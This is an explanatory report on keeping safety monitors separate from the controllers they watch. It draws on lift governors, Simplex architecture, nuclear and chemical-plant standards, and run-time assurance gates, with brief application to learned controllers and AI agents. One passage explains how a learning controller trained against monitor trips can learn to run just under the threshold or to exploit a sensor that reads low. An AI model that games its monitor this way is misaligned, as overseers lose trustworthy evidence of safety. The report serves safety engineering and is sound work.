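# Separating a safety monitor from the controller it watches, in engineered systems and in AI

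## Controllers, monitors and overrides

A safety monitor is a part of a machine that watches for signs of danger while another part, the controller, does the machine's work. Lifts, airliners and some fighter aircraft have both. The controller may be a pilot, a control program, a neural network trained for the task, or an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software). Engineers add a monitor because they cannot show that the controller is safe on its own. The monitor is usually much simpler than the controller. It does little or nothing during normal operation, but near a dangerous limit it either takes command away from the controller or warns someone who can. The protection it provides depends on whether it still works after the controller has gone wrong, which depends on how much the two have in common.

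### A lift and its governor

In an ordinary cable lift, a motor raises and lowers the car, and the controller, an electronic motor control, sets the speed. The speed governor has its own wheel, with a thin rope that loops around it, runs next to the main ropes and is fixed to the car. The car pulls this rope, so the wheel turns in step with the car, whatever speed the motor control has calculated. The lift manufacturer TK Elevator's *governor module* page describes how the governor stops the car mechanically. When the wheel passes a preset speed, a jaw seizes the thin rope. The car keeps descending, so the stopped rope pulls a lever on the car, which presses a set of safety jaws against the guide rails. The car halts in about 6.5 inches. A switch on the governor also cuts power to the drive.

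The governor is the safety monitor. An override blocks or replaces the controller's command when the monitor finds danger, and the governor overrides the motor control when it trips. The fallback is the simple, trusted behaviour that then takes over. In a lift, the fallback is gripping the rails. A fallback does not have to do the machine's job well, so the passengers may be stuck between floors, but they are safe.

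A monitor can fail by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. The California Code of Regulations' *Section 3036*, which covers lifts contracted for before October 1998, limits both failures by restricting the speed at which a lift's governor trips. The governor must trip at no less than 115 percent of the lift's rated speed, so that it does not stop a car running only slightly fast, and it must trip below a fixed maximum. For a lift rated at 500 feet per minute, the jaws must close between 575 and 625 feet per minute. The governor's switch must normally cut the power sooner, at no more than 563 feet per minute. Once open, the switch stays open until someone resets it by hand, so the motor control cannot resume driving the car by itself.

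The timing of an override matters because a machine can become impossible to save before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the fallback can still keep the system out of danger, and an override is useful only if it comes while the machine is in one of those states. A rough equivalent in lift law is the European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which requires a device against free fall that can stop the lift car at its rated load and the highest speed the installer anticipates. The requirement does not cover heavier loads or higher speeds.

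### Alarms, gates and safeguards in the loop

Many monitors cannot override the controller. A passive monitor can only record or raise an alarm, so someone or something else must act on it. Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident over Arizona in May 2016 that shows how dangerous that dependence can be. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. Both warnings were correct, but neither could move the controls. At about the time of the third call, an automatic ground-collision system, which the Air Force had begun fitting to the jets less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up.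 The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

This is a single case, and about as favourable to the override as possible because the pilot was unconscious. A conscious pilot might well have responded to the first warning. But the comparison is unusually clean, since all the watchers were following the same dive and only one had authority over the aircraft. A monitor that never acts prevents nothing by itself. A "non-interfering override" therefore avoids the contradiction its name suggests by observing constantly and using its authority only when a limit is near.

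The usual way to hold authority in reserve is a gate, a checkpoint through which every command must pass before it takes effect. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function. At each moment the gate receives the state of the system, *x*, and the command the controller wants, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and it puts out the command that actually reaches the machine, *u*<sub>act</sub>. It has two aims, in strict order: keep the system within its safety constraints, and keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as the first aim allows. For most of a flight the two commands are identical. Near the limit, some gates swap in the fallback's command and others change the controller's command by as little as they can. (An override can also act further down the line. In the lift, the governor's switch works as a gate on the motor's power, while the jaws on the rails bypass the motor altogether.)

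An in-loop safeguard shapes the controller's actions, or its training, continually and not only at the limit. In every lift, for example, part of the motor control eases off the motor whenever the car runs slightly fast. For controllers that learn by trial and error, Hobbs and colleagues name two common forms. Engineers can change the quantity the controller is trained to maximise so that risky behaviour scores worse, or they can put an override, called a shield, around the controller while it learns. A shield may be built exactly like a gate, but unlike a gate added after training, it affects what the controller learns to do.

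| | Passive monitor | Gate with an override | In-loop safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| In normal running | Measures and records | Passes every command unchanged | Shapes commands or training all the time |
| Near the limit | Raises an alarm | Blocks or replaces the command | Corrects more strongly |
| Prevention depends on | Whoever answers the alarm | The monitor and its fallback | The control loop itself |
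| In a lift | A speed display in the caretaker's office | The governor's power switch | Speed regulation inside the motor control |

Most machines need more than one of these. A lift that relied on its governor alone would stop abruptly every time the motor ran too fast, and in-loop regulation makes such stops rare. But that regulation is part of the motor control, so if the motor control crashes, the speed correction stops too, and the governor is there for that situation.

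### Three senses of "non-interfering"

People who call a monitor non-interfering can mean different things. One meaning is that the monitor leaves the controller alone until a limit is near. California's lift rules, for example, require the governor's rope to run "free and clear of the governor jaws" during normal operation.

Isolation concerns influence in the opposite direction. A monitor is isolated when the controller's faults and actions cannot affect it. The European directive requires the anti-fall device to be independent of whatever the car hangs from, so that a snapped rope cannot disable it. It also requires the car's movement to depend on safety devices in a separate electrical circuit. The designer must also make it impossible to start the lift while the anti-fall device is out of position. This last rule covers a monitor that someone has disabled or forgotten to refit, which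 isolation alone does not.

Training separation, the third meaning, matters only for controllers that learn. It holds when nobody uses the monitor's verdicts to train the controller. A conventional lift has it automatically, because its motor control does not learn.

A design can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the mechanical governor with a few lines in the motor-control program. These lines read the speed sensor that the program already uses, and do nothing below 115 percent of rated speed. This monitor has perfect restraint but no isolation, because the controller and monitor fail together if the program freezes or the sensor sticks.

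Suppose the manufacturer moves those lines to a separate computer with its own sensor and power, and then lets a learning program tune the motor control, with a penalty each time the monitor trips. This design has restraint and isolation but no longer has training separation. The learning program might find that running at 114 percent all day incurs no penalty. If the monitor's sensor reads low on one stretch of the shaft, it might find that too. The penalty could also teach the motor control to drive more gently, so such training is not simply a mistake. But the absence of trips becomes weaker evidence that the lift is safe, because the controller has been trained to avoid tripping the monitor.

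Even a design with all three properties can fail from a common cause, a single fault or false assumption that disables both controller and monitor. If the building's plans give the wrong rated speed, the installer will set both the motor control and the governor to it, and separate wiring will not help. How much a second, separate part lowers the probability of failure depends on how often such common-cause failures happen.

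### Where the idea came from in software

Mechanical governors are old, but the version for control software goes back to the Simplex architecture, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the problem it was first meant to address, which was that factories and defence systems kept outdated software because nobody dared to change it. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a plant turned down a proven process improvement, partly because the last change to the code had brought production down.

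The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha and colleagues pointed out that voting does not protect against design errors, because every copy has them, and that it makes upgrades nearly impossible. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, and if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

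Their alternative was to pair parts that behave differently but both meet the essential requirement, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger breathing. A trusted "safety unit" sat between the new software and the rest of the system to keep the software in a safe state. Separate regions of memory kept programming faults from spreading, and the safety unit could be given priority on the processor so that a runaway program would not deprive it of computing time. The group demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer must keep upright. They invited audiences to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The group reported that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

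Seto, Krogh and colleagues then brought the design to control engineers in two 1998 papers. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* applied it to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* argued that computer-controlled systems should be easy to modify safely while they are running.

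The general argument came in 2001, when Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives its three premises: complexity breeds bugs, some bugs are much harder to remove than others, and every budget is finite. Sha turned these into a simple formula for the chance that a program runs for a time *t* without failing,

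*R*(*t*) = e<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* the effort its developers spend on it, and *k* a constant. If a complex program gets through some period with a probability of 0.90, a program a tenth as complex that received the same effort would get through it with a probability of about 0.99. The formula is an illustration and not a measurement. It does make the reasoning visible, though. Complexity here means the number of cases someone has to check, so a small enough program can be verified, that is, shown to meet its requirements, when a large one cannot. Sha's conclusion was that reliability comes less from having many different versions than from having one simple core that secures the critical functions.

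Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later explained the method using sorting as an example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They can still use the fast one if they run the two in separate compartments and let the fast program reorder the items but never add, delete or alter any. They set a time limit for the fast program and check that its output is in order, which is quick to do. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever program or person does the fast sorting.

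Machines in motion are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposed an easier test, which is whether the command leads to a state that the simple controller can still stabilise. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct. In this report's terms, the complex program is the controller, the simple one is the fallback, and the logic that chooses between them is the safety monitor. Sha saw the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new, its secondary one derives from control laws with more than 25 years of service on the Boeing 747, and the aircraft should fly within the range that the older laws can keep stable. The controller need not be software. In one of Sha's examples, it is a hospital patient who presses a button for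 more morphine and whose behaviour engineers can't verify.

In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) acknowledges that Simplex is useless where engineers cannot divide the job into a safe minimum and desirable extras. It also protects only against faults that the developers thought of, and a corrupt sensor could have made the early pendulum fall.

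Learned controllers have revived interest in the design because they are the extreme case of a component that performs well but is hard to verify. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, put a Simplex layer around vehicles and robots that rely on large AI models. *GURU* (2026) extends the pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents, with a rules engine that chooses between the agents and verified algorithms. It is less clear whether the design carries over to agents built on language models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the adaptation as an open question because these agents fail through reasoning errors and protocol breaches, while the older methods address hardware faults and explicit logic errors.

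## Keeping the monitor's sensors, computers and power separate

To stop a machine in time, a safety monitor needs sensors, wiring, a device that compares the readings with a limit, power, and a valve, brake or breaker that acts on the result. The controller needs the same things, and one set is cheaper than two. But any item they share can let a fault spread from the controller to the monitor, or disable both at once. Engineers who want to isolate the monitor have to check each shared item individually, because a fault in just one can affect both systems.

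Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) covers these routes in its guidance on control systems for major-hazard chemical sites. The guidance was written when parts of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, were still drafts, so its coverage of digital technology is dated. The routes are the same today.

In a simple chemical plant, for example, two chemicals react in a vessel and give off heat. The controller holds the temperature steady by adjusting the cooling water and the feed of one chemical. The monitor stops the feed if the mixture gets too hot.

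### Sensors and wiring

If the controller and monitor share a sensor, a single fault can both cause a danger and keep the monitor from detecting it. For example, if both read the same thermometer and it sticks at a low value, the controller turns the cooling down because the mixture appears cold. The mixture overheats, but the monitor does nothing because the reading is still below its limit.

The obvious way to separate the monitor's sensing from the controller's is to give the monitor its own sensor, such as a second thermometer. HSE counts a sensor's connection to the process as part of the sensor, because a blocked pipe or closed valve can cut off a reading as completely as a broken gauge. Two gauges on one pipe are therefore only partly separate, since a single blockage can cut off both.

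What the second instrument measures also matters. A reacting mixture needs stirring so that the cooling reaches all of it. A sensor that counts the turns of the stirrer's shaft will show nothing wrong if the blades fall off, so HSE recommends measuring the torque on the shaft. For the same reason, it prefers measuring the flow of cooling water to relying on a signal that the pump has stopped.

Separate sensors can also be checked against each other. HSE suggests that the operator or the control system compare the monitor's reading with the controller's. A disagreement exposes a faulty sensor before the monitor is needed. If the comparison happens on the controller's side, the monitor has to send its readings but doesn't need to receive anything back.

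Wiring faults are mostly physical. A fire can burn through a bundle of cables, and a short circuit in the control cabinet can send a damaging voltage into the monitor. HSE advises against running independent systems through one multicore cable, and says that the more critical systems may need different routes through the plant. An electrical isolator, which passes a signal across a gap as light or through a magnetic field, blocks the damaging voltage but still transmits false readings.

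The monitor also needs a way to detect a broken sensor wire. A common type of analogue circuit uses a current of 4 milliamps for the lowest reading and 20 milliamps for the highest. A broken wire carries no current, so the monitor can distinguish it from a cold vessel and raise an alarm or shut the plant down.

Besides a bad voltage, a digital link can carry a flood of messages that ties up the monitor's processor, and an intruder can use it to change the limit at which the monitor acts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draft guide *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) treats independence of data communication as a requirement, in addition to physical, electrical and functional independence. NRC staff would accept a one-way hardware device as one barrier against unauthorised access. Such a device can be an optical fibre with a light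 source at the monitor's end and only a detector at the controller's. The control room can then display the monitor's readings, but commands cannot travel back along the fibre, even if software fails or a password is stolen. Authorised staff cannot adjust the monitor through it either.

### Processors and memory

A monitor that runs as a routine on the controller's computer stops when that computer freezes. A lift governor would have the same weakness if it were rewritten as a few lines of motor-control code. The controller's program can also overwrite the monitor's memory, or take so much processor time that the monitor checks a reading such as temperature too late.

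A separate computer blocks all of these faults. A cheaper barrier is a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the others and gives each one its own memory and a fixed share of processor time. The Carnegie Mellon group's pendulum demonstration relied on a similar partition. The monitor and the controller still share a chip, a clock and the hypervisor, so the partition contains faults in the controller's program but not faults in those shared parts.

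Like the voting computers that Sha's group criticised, two computers of the same type share their design errors. HSE describes identical control processors that check each other as "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure", a form of common-cause failure. According to the NRC guide, such an error can go undetected through all the usual testing until an unusual plant condition triggers it in every copy. The traditional answer is diversity, which means building the second system from different hardware and software, or from no software at all, as the designers of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station did for its backup protection system.

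Many "smart" sensors also contain software, which people may not expect, and a technician can change such a sensor's range by accident. HSE suggests using these sensors with a plain analogue output and no remote setting. It is also wary of motor controls that take commands over a digital network. It advises wiring the monitor's stop signal directly to the contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor, so that the signal does not pass through software.

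### Power and final actuators

How much a shared power supply matters depends on what the fallback has to do. If the safe action is to close a valve, designers can fit a spring that closes it and use compressed air to hold it open. Losing the air or the electricity then causes an unnecessary but safe shutdown.

Some fallbacks need power, though. A runaway reaction may need emergency cooling or an injection of inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. HSE treats everything these fallbacks rely on, including electricity, air and water, as part of the safety system. These supplies may need batteries or reservoirs, and someone has to test that the reserves are large enough.

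According to HSE, the final actuators, which are the valves and switches that carry out the monitor's decision, are frequently the least reliable part of the chain. A second valve in the feed pipe, operated only by the monitor, protects against a failure of the controller's regulating valve. Sharing the regulating valve would save money, but if the mixture is overheating because that valve has stuck open, the monitor can detect the danger and send the right command without stopping the feed. HSE adds that engineers should not assume a regulating valve can shut off a flow completely. The monitor's valve can seize if it stands idle for months, so some plants move it part of the way during normal running. HSE accepts this as a way to reveal faults but not as a substitute for a full test.

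A passive monitor relies on a person to act. HSE assumes that an operator will typically fail to take the right action one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred if exceptional care has gone into the alarms, instructions and training. If the alarm appears only on the controller's screens, the operator may never get the chance to act. HSE's guidance therefore calls for safety alarms that are independent of the process control system.

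### Maintenance staff and their tools

Technicians have access to both systems and can undo every barrier described so far. Someone who calibrates both thermometers against the same faulty instrument gives both the same error. Someone who closes a small valve to test the monitor's sensor, and forgets to reopen it, leaves the sensor cut off from the process it should measure. HSE wants test procedures to state how staff reconnect a sensor and verify that it is reconnected. A steel cabinet protects the monitor's electronics from radio interference, but not while a technician has the door open, so a plant may have to ban walkie-talkies during such work.

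Staff sometimes have to switch a monitor off to test or repair it. HSE asks for a procedure that covers who may authorise this, how the plant records it and who reviews it.

The problem also arises with remote diagnosis, because a supplier's engineer who logs in from elsewhere could start equipment unexpectedly, alter the monitor's software or slow its processor at a critical moment. HSE distinguishes sessions that can only observe, sessions that can operate the plant and sessions that can change software. It also asks designers to consider whether a fault could let a session exceed its limits. The same question applies to the permissions of AI agents.

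### What the nuclear and chemical rules demand

In nuclear plants, the monitor and its fallback belong to the "protection system". The main US rule on separating it from the control system is General Design Criterion 24, a design requirement in federal regulations. As NRC's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) summarises it, the two systems must be separate enough that a fully adequate protection system remains if any single part of the control system fails, or if any single protection part that the two systems share fails or is removed for maintenance. Engineers must also limit the connections between the systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

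Criterion 24 allows the protection and control systems to share a sensor, but only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements after losing it. For example, a reactor might shut down when at least two of its three pressure sensors read too high. It can lose one sensor and still shut down when it should. But if the control system also uses one of the three and that sensor fails, the other two can trigger a shutdown only if both work. A neighbouring rule, Criterion 21, requires protection against any single failure, so two sensors are not enough and the design breaks Criterion 24. Adding a fourth sensor solves the problem, because losing the shared one leaves three, any two of which can trigger a shutdown.

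The protection system has to tolerate an extra failure because the shared sensor may have caused the emergency. If that sensor failed and gave a low reading, the control system might raise the pressure, and the protection system would then have to handle a real emergency with one sensor already lost.

Criterion 25 also requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the systems that control the nuclear reaction. Isolation alone cannot ensure this, because a monitor in its own room with its own power would still fail to meet the requirement if its fallback were too slow.

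IEC 61511 is the corresponding standard for chemical plants and refineries. It calls the controller the "basic process control system" and the monitor, with its own sensors and valves, the "safety instrumented system". According to *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group called The 61508 Association, complying with the standard means considering separation in the sensors, wiring, computers and final valves or switches.

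IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction a company may claim for its control system. Under HSE's own figures for such a limit, a company may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or that it fails on fewer than one in ten occasions when the plant needs it to act. If the company claims a better rate to show that the plant is safe enough, the control system itself becomes safety equipment. HSE also advises companies to count control system failures among the events that start accidents, and not to count the control system as a layer of protection against them.

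A controller can take on a safety role without anyone intending it. HSE gives the example of a program that measures out ingredients for a batch. If the wrong quantities would set off an unintended reaction, the plant's safety depends on that program, and something other than the control system has to guard against the program's mistakes.

### Separate boxes or one platform

Suppliers have been bringing the two systems closer together. The 61508 Association describes four arrangements, and in 2017 it found that the "integrated" arrangement was increasingly prevalent and the "common" arrangement was still rare.

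| Design | What controller and monitor share | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No equipment or network | Two sets of equipment and engineering tools, often from two suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | As above, plus the link to protect |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation | Firewalls, access controls and separate teams |
| Common | The computer that runs both programs, and possibly its rack | Showing that the two programs cannot affect each other |

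Buying the controller and its monitor from different suppliers reduces the risk of common-cause failures, because separate design teams are less likely to make the same mistake. The 61508 Association points out that this gives only "some assurance", because the buyer is assuming that the products differ in the ways that matter. A single supplier knows both halves of its platform, so it can deliberately build in differences and have an outside body certify the result.

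That is a fair reply about the product, but the plant's own engineers still have to program it. On a single platform, the same person may set up, modify and test both systems, and carry the same misunderstanding into each. The 61508 Association recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams, but these measures reduce the saving. The Association also expects products in all four arrangements to be certified, so a certificate is not enough to choose between them.

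Software changes are a second point of disagreement. Engineers alter control programs far more often than monitors. An integrated design handles these changes about as well as an air-gapped one, because the monitor still has its own computer that staff can identify and lock. In a common design, both programs may run on the same processor. Tools exist to keep them apart, but The 61508 Association considers their independence harder to demonstrate.

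Security is a clearer reason for separation. The 61508 Association judges that cyber risk rises with integration, and a shared workstation is a difficult case because an intruder who controls it has the tool for rewriting the monitor. Defenders of integration can answer that passwords, firewalls or a second workstation reserved for the monitor would reduce this risk, and that a common design may detect more of its own faults. The Association says that a common design may have advantages in some circumstances but may require significant extra technical and organisational work. That seems right, so a buyer should compare the cost of two systems with the cost of one system plus the cost of showing that it behaves like two separate systems.

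### The nuclear argument over diversity

Nuclear operators face a sharper version of this dispute, because for them the question is often whether to add a second, different protection system behind the digital one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, their US trade body, objects to making this the standard remedy. Its draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023) argues that diverse systems make a plant more complex, cost more to run and maintain, and divert resources from work that matters more to safety. It also argues that they adequately address only some causes of common failure.

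The Nuclear Energy Institute proposes starting with an analysis of the particular plant. Analysts list the commands that would be dangerous in some situation, such as opening a valve at the wrong moment. They treat a dangerous command as a common-cause failure if it could occur in several duplicate channels and lead to core damage or a large release of radioactivity. They then trace what could produce it and choose countermeasures in proportion to the risk. The Institute accepts that a diverse system is one useful countermeasure where the analysis supports it.

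The Nuclear Energy Institute cites a tenfold average fall in the estimated frequency of core damage at US plants between 1992 and 2020 as evidence that focusing on the largest risks works. This is weak support for the point about diversity, because the figure covers the whole industry over 28 years and does not separate plants that relied on diverse systems from those that did not.

The main objection to the Institute's approach is that analysts can choose countermeasures only for causes they have thought of. The defects that worry the NRC survived testing because nobody noticed them. A different system might keep working despite such a defect, even if no one identifies it. The Institute's supporters can answer that the second system is only assumed to be different until someone analyses it, and that it brings its own faults and upkeep. Both points are sound. Which matters more depends on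 how often supposedly different systems fail together, and that has to be measured.

US policy has moved some way towards the industry's position. In December 2025 the NRC proposed to adopt the 2018 edition of the main engineering standard for nuclear safety systems (*Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*, 2025). Unlike the 1991 edition, which the regulations already use, the 2018 edition has a clause on evaluating common-cause failure. Only the clause's first sentence would bind applicants. It requires the design to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat the safety function, but doesn't specify how. Under a policy the commissioners had already approved, applicants may use risk estimates, and they may rely on preventive design or on limiting the consequences instead of on diversity. They must still show that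 they have found and addressed the vulnerabilities.

In July 2026 the NRC published a broader proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would let an applicant depart from a General Design Criterion, in principle including Criterion 24, by justifying the departure in the licence application instead of requesting a separate exemption. The NRC says its review of the justification would not change. The proposal was evidently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

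The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert advisory body, supports the July proposal with reservations. In its letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee warns that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally introduce new vulnerabilities. It also questions the assumption that a new type of reactor has enough layers of protection simply because it complies with the existing rules, which grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors. Some newer designs combine protection and safety systems in one integrated architecture and have little operating history. The committee suggests that their developers may need to assess the layers separately.

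## How an override decides when to act

A monitor with its own sensors, computer and power supply can still act too late. It has to intervene while the machine is in the safe set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe, so it needs a way to determine where that set ends.

### Allowed states and safe states

Hobbs and colleagues express each safety requirement as a quantity that must never fall below zero. For a car approaching a wall, that quantity is its distance to the wall. The states that meet every requirement make up the allowed set. The safe set contains only the allowed states from which the fallback can still keep every requirement met.

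Suppose the fallback is full braking, which slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping from a speed *v* then takes *v*²/(2 × 8) metres. With 50 metres to go, the highest recoverable speed is

√(2 × 8 × 50) ≈ 28.3 metres per second,

or about 102 kilometres per hour. A car doing 35 metres per second at the same point will reach the wall at about 20.6 metres per second, even if it brakes fully from that instant.

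Real brakes take time to respond. If 0.2 seconds pass between the measurement and the braking, a car moving at *v* metres per second travels another 0.2*v* metres before it starts to slow, and the highest recoverable speed drops to about 26.7 metres per second.

| Distance to the wall | Highest recoverable speed, braking at 8 m/s² | The same with a 0.2-second delay | Braking at 5 m/s² (a wet road, say), no delay |
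|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12.6 m/s | 11.1 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| 50 m | 28.3 m/s | 26.7 m/s | 22.4 m/s |
| 100 m | 40.0 m/s | 38.4 m/s | 31.6 m/s |

As the last column shows, the safe set depends on the fallback as well as the machine. Control engineers use the term "viability kernel" for the largest safe set that any controller could achieve. A simple fallback usually protects a smaller set.

The fallback also has to bring the machine to a state it can stay in. A car can stand still, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback might end with it circling at a safe height. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses "parking orbits" for a spacecraft approaching another. These are ellipses around the other craft on which the approaching one can drift indefinitely without using fuel.

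### One cycle of a switching gate

In the Simplex architecture, the gate repeats a cycle many times a second. This example uses the same car, with a cycle of 0.1 seconds and, for simplicity, no braking delay.

1. The gate reads the state. The car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 27 metres per second.
2. It predicts where the controller's command would lead. The controller is asking for an acceleration of 2 m/s², so in 0.1 seconds the car would be 47.3 metres away and moving at 27.2 metres per second.
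3. It compares the prediction with the safe set. From 47.3 metres, the highest recoverable speed is 27.5 metres per second, so the predicted state is just inside.
4. It passes the command or switches to the fallback. Here it passes the command.
5. If the fallback is already in charge, the gate decides whether to return control.

On the next cycle, the same command would put the car 44.6 metres from the wall at 27.4 metres per second. The limit at that distance is 26.7, so the gate rejects the command and brakes. The car is still in the safe set when the braking starts, and it stops about a metre short of the wall. If the gate had checked only the current state, it would have allowed the second command, and the car would have hit the wall.

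Engineers often describe the edge of the safe set with a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. For the car, *h* = 16*d* − *v*², where *d* is the distance left. A practical gate keeps a small margin *ε* and switches to the fallback when *h*(*x*) ≤ *ε*. (Hobbs and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, which would put the fallback in charge in the middle of the safe set and the controller in charge at its edge.)

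The fifth step has two versions. An unlatched gate returns control as soon as the controller's commands are acceptable again. This interrupts the job least, but if the controller keeps pushing towards the limit, the gate will switch back and forth, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A latched gate keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, and the switch on a lift governor stays open until someone resets it.

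In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built one override that returns control automatically and one that needs a person to release it. The first machine balances a rod on the end of a rotating arm. Its monitor calculates an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. A fallback controller takes over from a neural network when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when the index has fallen to 0.1. The second machine, a small rover, stops if an obstacle comes too close and stays stopped until a human operator acknowledges the stop.

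A machine can have both kinds of gate. Dunlap and colleagues propose an unlatched gate for routine corrections and a latched gate as a backup. The latched gate would act when the unlatched one is not enough, when a fault has undermined it, or when an operator wants to pause and investigate.

### Calculating the safe set in advance or simulating the fallback

The car's safe set can be described in one line of algebra, but for most machines it is much harder to find. Engineers can calculate it beforehand and store the result. The balancing rod has four state variables (two angles and how fast each is changing), and Nesti and colleagues approximated its safe set by a four-dimensional ellipsoid. Calculating the instability index then takes less than half a microsecond. But the ellipsoid has to fit inside the true safe set, which has a more complicated shape, so the gate will sometimes switch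 when the fallback could still have kept the system safe.

The alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. On each cycle, the gate takes the state that the controller's command would lead to and calculates the path the machine would follow if the fallback took over there. It accepts the command if the whole path stays in the allowed set and ends in a small region where the machine can remain safely, for example at a standstill. Designers don't have to work out the full safe set, because the gate tests only one state per cycle. The F-16 system does this by predicting the path of its one manoeuvre, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and checking it against a map of the terrain.

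Simulation handles a changing environment better, since the gate needs only new inputs, not a new safe set. But errors grow as the simulated path gets longer. The computer also checks the path only at separate points, so the path could leave the allowed set between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest checking at closer points or tightening the limits where it is not.

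Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. How well the fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they calculated a separate safe set for each range of curvature. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and counts a state as safe only if it is safe for every curvature the robot may meet. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond cycle.

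Both approaches judge the controller by whether the fallback could take over, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can be too strict. Suppose a car is about to cross a railway line and its fallback is to brake to a halt. Once the car is close enough, braking would leave it on the tracks, so the gate stops it short of the line, even if driving straight across would be safe. The paper compares two methods that differ on this point. Model predictive shielding tests only whether the fallback could take over at the next cycle. Gatekeeper looks for the latest moment at which the fallback could take over, so it can find a plan to cross first and brake afterwards. The paper proves that gatekeeper lets the controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others too. However, gatekeeper has to simulate the controller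 as well as the fallback, and if the controller departs from that simulation halfway across, stopping may no longer be safe.

### Adjusting the command instead of replacing it

A switch offers only two commands, the controller's and the fallback's. A continuous filter can choose any command the machine is able to carry out, and it picks the one closest to what the controller asked for that still meets a safety condition. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. On each cycle the filter solves

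*u*<sub>act</sub> = the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖², subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

As before, *u*<sub>des</sub> is the controller's command and *u*<sub>act</sub> is the one that takes effect. *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* would change under the command *u*. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with it. The condition allows the machine to approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly, and at the edge *h* must not fall at all. If there is always an available command that satisfies the condition, *h* is a control barrier function.

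For the car, let *u* be the acceleration and let *α*(*h*) simply equal *h*. The condition then becomes

*u* ≤ −8 + *h*/(2*v*).

At a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the acceleration limit is +2 m/s², so the driver may still accelerate gently. At 24 metres per second the limit is −3.3 m/s², which is moderate braking. At 28.3 metres per second, the edge of the safe set, it is −8 m/s², which is maximum braking. A switch would have done nothing at 24 metres per second and then braked fully near 28.

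The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. Engineers can use *α* to make it start later, but it then has to act more sharply. If *α*(*h*) is 4*h* instead, the filter allows any ordinary acceleration at 24 metres per second, and at 27 it requires braking of 2.7 m/s².

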